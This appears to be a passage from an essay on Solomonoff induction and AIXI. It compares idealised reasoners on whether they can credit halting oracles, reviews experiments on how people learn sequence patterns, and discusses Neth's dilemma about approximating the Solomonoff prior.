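The table compares AIXI with its rivals on whether they can come to believe that the aliens' box is a halting oracle, whether they can reason about a world that contains themselves, and whether a computer can approximate them.

| Ideal | Can it credit a halting oracle? | Can it reason about itself? | Can a computer approximate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No, though it can learn to predict the box's answers | No, its hypotheses leave out AIXI | In the limit, for near-optimal versions with a fixed lifetime or that count rewards as they arrive |
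| Broader priors | Yes, if their language can describe the oracle, but each leaves out some stronger device | Not automatically, since an agent that plans with the prior may fall outside it | Some can in the limit, but none that covers every limit-computable sequence |
| Reflective-oracle agents | Only if the reflective oracle is not limit computable | Yes, including in games against equally powerful agents | In the limit, with a suitable reflective oracle |
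| Infra-Bayesian agents | Half of the claim, unless someone adds an uncomputable hypothesis | Partly, by leaving open what they cannot model | It depends on their hypotheses, and efficient methods are still lacking for many problems |
| Logical inductors | Yes, with some positive probability in the limit | Yes, about their own later prices | Yes, a program can run one, but far too slowly to be useful |

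Logical inductors come closest to a "yes" in every column, but they only set prices and do not choose actions.

How much the column about oracles should count depends on whether Dai's intuition holds up on reflection. His story encourages readers to find the scientists' tests convincing. This judgement looks unstable, because learning that an enormous ordinary computer could pass the same tests is a good reason to withdraw it. Even the experts Friedman and Chow disagreed about the crystal ball.

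These are the opinions of a few people who chose to join an online discussion. A better test would be to tell a large sample of people about the box and ask them how likely it is to be an oracle, then explain how a powerful computer could imitate one and ask again.

A weaker judgement is that nobody should be certain in advance that halting oracles do not exist. People who learn about the limits of testing have no reason to abandon it, since those limits are a reason for doubt, not certainty. This weaker judgement is also enough to count against AIXI, because a perfect reasoner could learn from evidence that the scientists cannot use.

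Suppose a perfect reasoner gives the oracle hypothesis a weight of $2^{-50}$ and otherwise uses AIXI's hypotheses. The scientists ask the box whether Chaitin's constant $\Omega$ is greater than one half. This is a halting question, because a program can approximate $\Omega$ from below and halt if its estimate passes one half. Each further question halves the range in which $\Omega$ can lie, so each answer gives one binary digit. Each correct digit has a probability of about one half under AIXI's combined hypotheses and a probability of one under the oracle hypothesis. After 200 correct answers, which take just over eight days, the oracle hypothesis is about $2^{150}$ times as probable as all of AIXI's hypotheses together, if we ignore constants.

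AIXI's hypotheses include enormous ordinary computers. But such a computer could get all 200 digits right only if its program were about 200 bits long, so it would start with a very low weight. The scientists cannot draw this conclusion themselves because, unlike a reasoner that could work out the digits, they don't know whether the digits are correct.

The weaker judgement does not determine which replacement to choose, since AIXI itself would satisfy it with one extra hypothesis. The judgement is also less clear for more powerful devices. Someone who gives the first box a small probability may have no settled opinion about a device that decides every statement of set theory, because she may doubt that all of those statements have definite answers.

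### How people learn patterns

Psychologists have tested a different part of the theory, its preference for short programs. Their experiments help to show whether people reason at all like Solomonoff's predictor, but they provide no evidence about belief in uncomputable worlds, since every rule and sequence they use is computable.

In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played people a short sequence of two tones, A and B, and asked them to respond when a tone was wrong. The paper describes each sequence in a small language with instructions to stay on the same tone, switch to the other, and repeat something a given number of times. Repetitions can contain other repetitions, so AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB are equally complex even though one is twice as long.

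For ten sequences of 16 tones, the length of the shortest description had a correlation of 0.98 with how hard people found it to spot the errors. People did about equally well on tones that alternated throughout and on eight As followed by eight Bs, as the theory predicts. For sequences of six tones, description length made no reliable difference once the researchers excluded AAAAAA. People can probably remember six tones without compressing them.

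Planton and colleagues also tested six earlier measures of complexity. One of them estimates a string's Kolmogorov complexity from how often small Turing machines produce it, which makes it the closest of the six to the Solomonoff prior. On 77 sequences of 6 to 12 tones, heard by 88 people, this measure did worse than the small language by 51 points on a standard statistical score, where a difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. It treats any longer sequence as much more complex, but people found ABAAAB about as hard as AAAAAABBBBBB.

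The most successful measure assumed that people sometimes miss the shortest description. ABBAAB consists of three pairs, AB, BA and AB, and each pair follows the same instructions. But people tend to group identical tones and hear A, BB, AA, B, which takes longer to describe. Accounting for this tendency improved the score by another 9 points. The researchers chose the longer sequences partly with their own language in mind, which may have favoured this measure. However, it also did best on the shorter sequences, and the researchers tested every suitable sequence of those lengths.

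Unlike a universal machine, this language is so limited that a computer can always find the shortest description. *The language of geometry* (2017) reports that description length in a related language also predicted adults' errors in remembering sequences of locations. A version with fewer instructions suited children and Munduruku participants from the Amazon. The choice of language is arbitrary in Solomonoff's theory, but psychologists can investigate which language fits people best, and the answer may differ between groups.

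People can also learn rules that need a much richer language. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested 389 people on 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. On each trial, participants saw a list, typed what they thought the rule would produce, and then saw the correct answer. Nearly everyone needed at most three examples to learn a rule that repeats each number, turning 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. About half never learned a rule that outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. On average, people were right 52 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses would almost never be right.

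Rule and colleagues compared six computer models with these results. One model, Enumerate, works through possible programs systematically, which is the obvious way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. It fell well short of human accuracy even with tens of millions of steps, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Two models that gradually improve their best guess matched people with 500,000 steps per trial.

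With 5,000 steps, only the researchers' model, MPL, still came close. It searches for short recipes that build a program from the examples, such as memorising them all and then merging what they have in common. The researchers estimate that a person who takes half a minute to answer might consider between 30 and 6,000 possibilities, depending on how long each one takes. But MPL never made a correct prediction for twelve of the rules, including reversing a list and finding its largest number, which people got right well over half the time.

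Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, reduced the search much further. Their model uses a language model to suggest rules in English and write each one as code, then gives more weight to rules with short English descriptions whose code fits the examples. With only five suggestions, it was far better at predicting how hard people would find 250 list rules than a model by Rule and colleagues that searched 500,000 programs. But language models learn from human writing, so the good fit may come from picking up human habits rather than from the preference for short descriptions.

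The model also reproduces a human error. In one experiment, people saw example numbers from an unknown category. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to conclude the category was "numbers around 30", and they kept to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end, people concluded the category was multiples of three and ignored the 31. A perfect Bayesian who treats the examples as independent draws would reach the same conclusion in either order. The model makes the human error because it keeps only a few hypotheses at a time and revises them as it goes.

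More computing power does not always make such a model more humanlike. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also applied theirs to Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. As they increased the computing power, the model's answers first became more like people's, then less so.

Prior learning also affects which patterns people find simple. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, asked 96 people to learn, recall and continue melodies. Their model saves useful pieces of program in one library for the current melody and another for all melodies, so familiar patterns become shorter to describe and easier to find. It fitted 53 participants best. A model with a single library was best for 21 and a fixed grammar for 17, while the other 5 were best fitted by one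 of two models that store only repetitions.

When participants misremembered a melody, they replaced part of it with a simpler pattern about five times as often as they copied earlier notes. The model also best predicted how people would continue the melodies, though its predicted error rates correlated only weakly (0.23) with participants' actual error rates.

Solomonoff's predictor also benefits from experience, since a melody that resembles an earlier one needs only a short additional program. But it would never miss a pattern by stopping its search too soon. These experiments support the idea that people prefer short descriptions, which fits Solomonoff's theory. But they also suggest that people, unlike the predictor, find those descriptions by a limited search in a language that changes as they learn.

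### A dilemma about approximations

Even if people don't reason like Solomonoff's predictor, it might still be an ideal they should try to follow. Nobody can follow it exactly, so they would have to approximate it. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that advising people to approximate it conflicts with the usual defence of the arbitrary choice of universal machine.

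Suppose the data so far are ten 0s. On an ordinary machine, the program "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever", so we might expect another 0. On a contrived machine, the second program is shorter, and the prior may favour a 1. Defenders of the theory reply that such disagreements disappear with enough data.

Their reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let the distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

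$$d(p,q) = \sup_A\, |p(A) - q(A)|$$

If $q$ gives positive probability to every event that $p$ does, then with $p$-probability 1 the distance between $p$ and $q$ shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. Neth argues that Solomonoff priors meet this condition because each one dominates the others.

The theorem applies to probability distributions, but the Solomonoff prior $M$ is only a semimeasure, so some probability is missing. Neth regards this as a problem in its own right, because someone whose probabilities don't add up properly can be led to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. One solution is to normalise $M$, which means sharing out the missing probability at each step:

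$$\Lambda(x1) = \Lambda(x)\,\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}, \qquad \Lambda(x0) = \Lambda(x) - \Lambda(x1)$$

The normalised prior $\Lambda$ (lambda) starts at 1 for the empty string. If $M$ gives a probability of 0.5 that the next bit is 0 and 0.3 that it is 1, $\Lambda$ gives 0.625 and 0.375. But normalising makes the prior harder to approximate, because estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Another solution is to leave $M$ as it is and treat the missing probability as the chance that the data end. Neth's dilemma arises with either solution.

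The other standard objection to Solomonoff's theory is that nobody can compute $M$. Defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by running programs for a fixed time and ignoring any later output. But we can use an approximation only if we can calculate its probabilities, so it must be computable. By Putnam's argument, it then gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may rule out a different sequence, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies.

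Two predictors from Putnam's argument show what can go wrong. One is Laplace's rule, and the other is an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that 1s and 0s alternate forever. After the sequence 1010101010, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.5 that the next bit is 1, while the mixture gives 0.9998. If the pattern continues, the probability the mixture gives to its never ending approaches 1, but Laplace's rule always gives this probability zero. The distance between the two predictors therefore approaches 1, the largest possible value, even though both have received the same data.

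Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that this can happen whenever one distribution gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out. The first distribution must then also give positive probability to the two coming to disagree as much as possible. Neth concludes that approximations to the Solomonoff prior may disagree forever, whether they approximate the prior for different machines or for the same machine in different ways. Allowing more computing time for each new bit does not solve the problem, because a program that does this is still a single computable predictor.

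If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same events, their predictions would converge, but they would all have to rule out some computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind.

Defenders of the theory therefore have to choose between convergence, which requires the uncomputable prior that nobody can use, and a usable method, in which the choice of machine may affect predictions forever. This is a problem for anyone who claims that the Solomonoff prior is an objective starting point for science, but not for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses someone's personal assumptions.

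### A standard that nobody can follow

One reply is that an approximation is only a tool. People calculate with 3.14 without believing that π is exactly 3.14, and someone could likewise adopt $M$ as her prior and use a program to estimate its values. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can adopt an uncomputable prior, since it seems plausible that any physical reasoner can represent and act on only a computable one. The comparison with π is also weak, because we know how far 3.14 is from π, but no program can compute in general how far an estimate of $M$ is from the true value.

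A better reply is that an ideal can be useful for judging predictions even if nobody can use it to make them. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a kind of gold standard. Suppose a predictor has a log loss of 1,000 bits on some data, and someone later finds a 200-bit program that prints exactly those data. $M$ must give the data a probability of at least $2^{-200}$, so its loss is at most 200 bits. We know, therefore, that the predictor did at least 800 bits worse than $M$, even though nobody has computed $M$.

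We cannot use $M$ in the same way to show that a predictor did as well as possible, because someone might always find a shorter program. The result also depends on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine shifts it by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow. Neth's dilemma is therefore a much weaker objection to using the Solomonoff prior as a standard for judging predictors than to using it as a guide.

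The Solomonoff prior even has an advantage as a standard over some broader priors, because we often could not tell whether someone had met the broader standard. Suppose a predictor loses 1,000 bits on the signal from the radio beacon, and someone suggests that the signal consists of the digits of $\Omega$. If so, Schmidhuber's broader prior, which is a more demanding standard, would have lost only a small, fixed number of bits. But to show that the predictor fell short of it, we would have to confirm that the digits are correct, and no program can do that. This is a good reason to judge human predictions by $M$, but it does not justify a perfect reasoner in ruling out the oracle.

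Someone who wants practical guidance needs to know how well a method works in limited time. The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents provide this information for some kinds of problem, but the logical induction criterion does not.

A limited reasoner also cannot start with every hypothesis it might need. The model by Piriyakulkij and colleagues considers a few at a time and generates new ones as more evidence arrives. A person can do the same when aliens tell her about halting oracles, even if she has never thought of such a device. The drawback is that she may reach different conclusions when the same evidence comes in a different order. AIXI avoids this problem because it starts with every hypothesis it will ever have, but that also means it can never add the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle.
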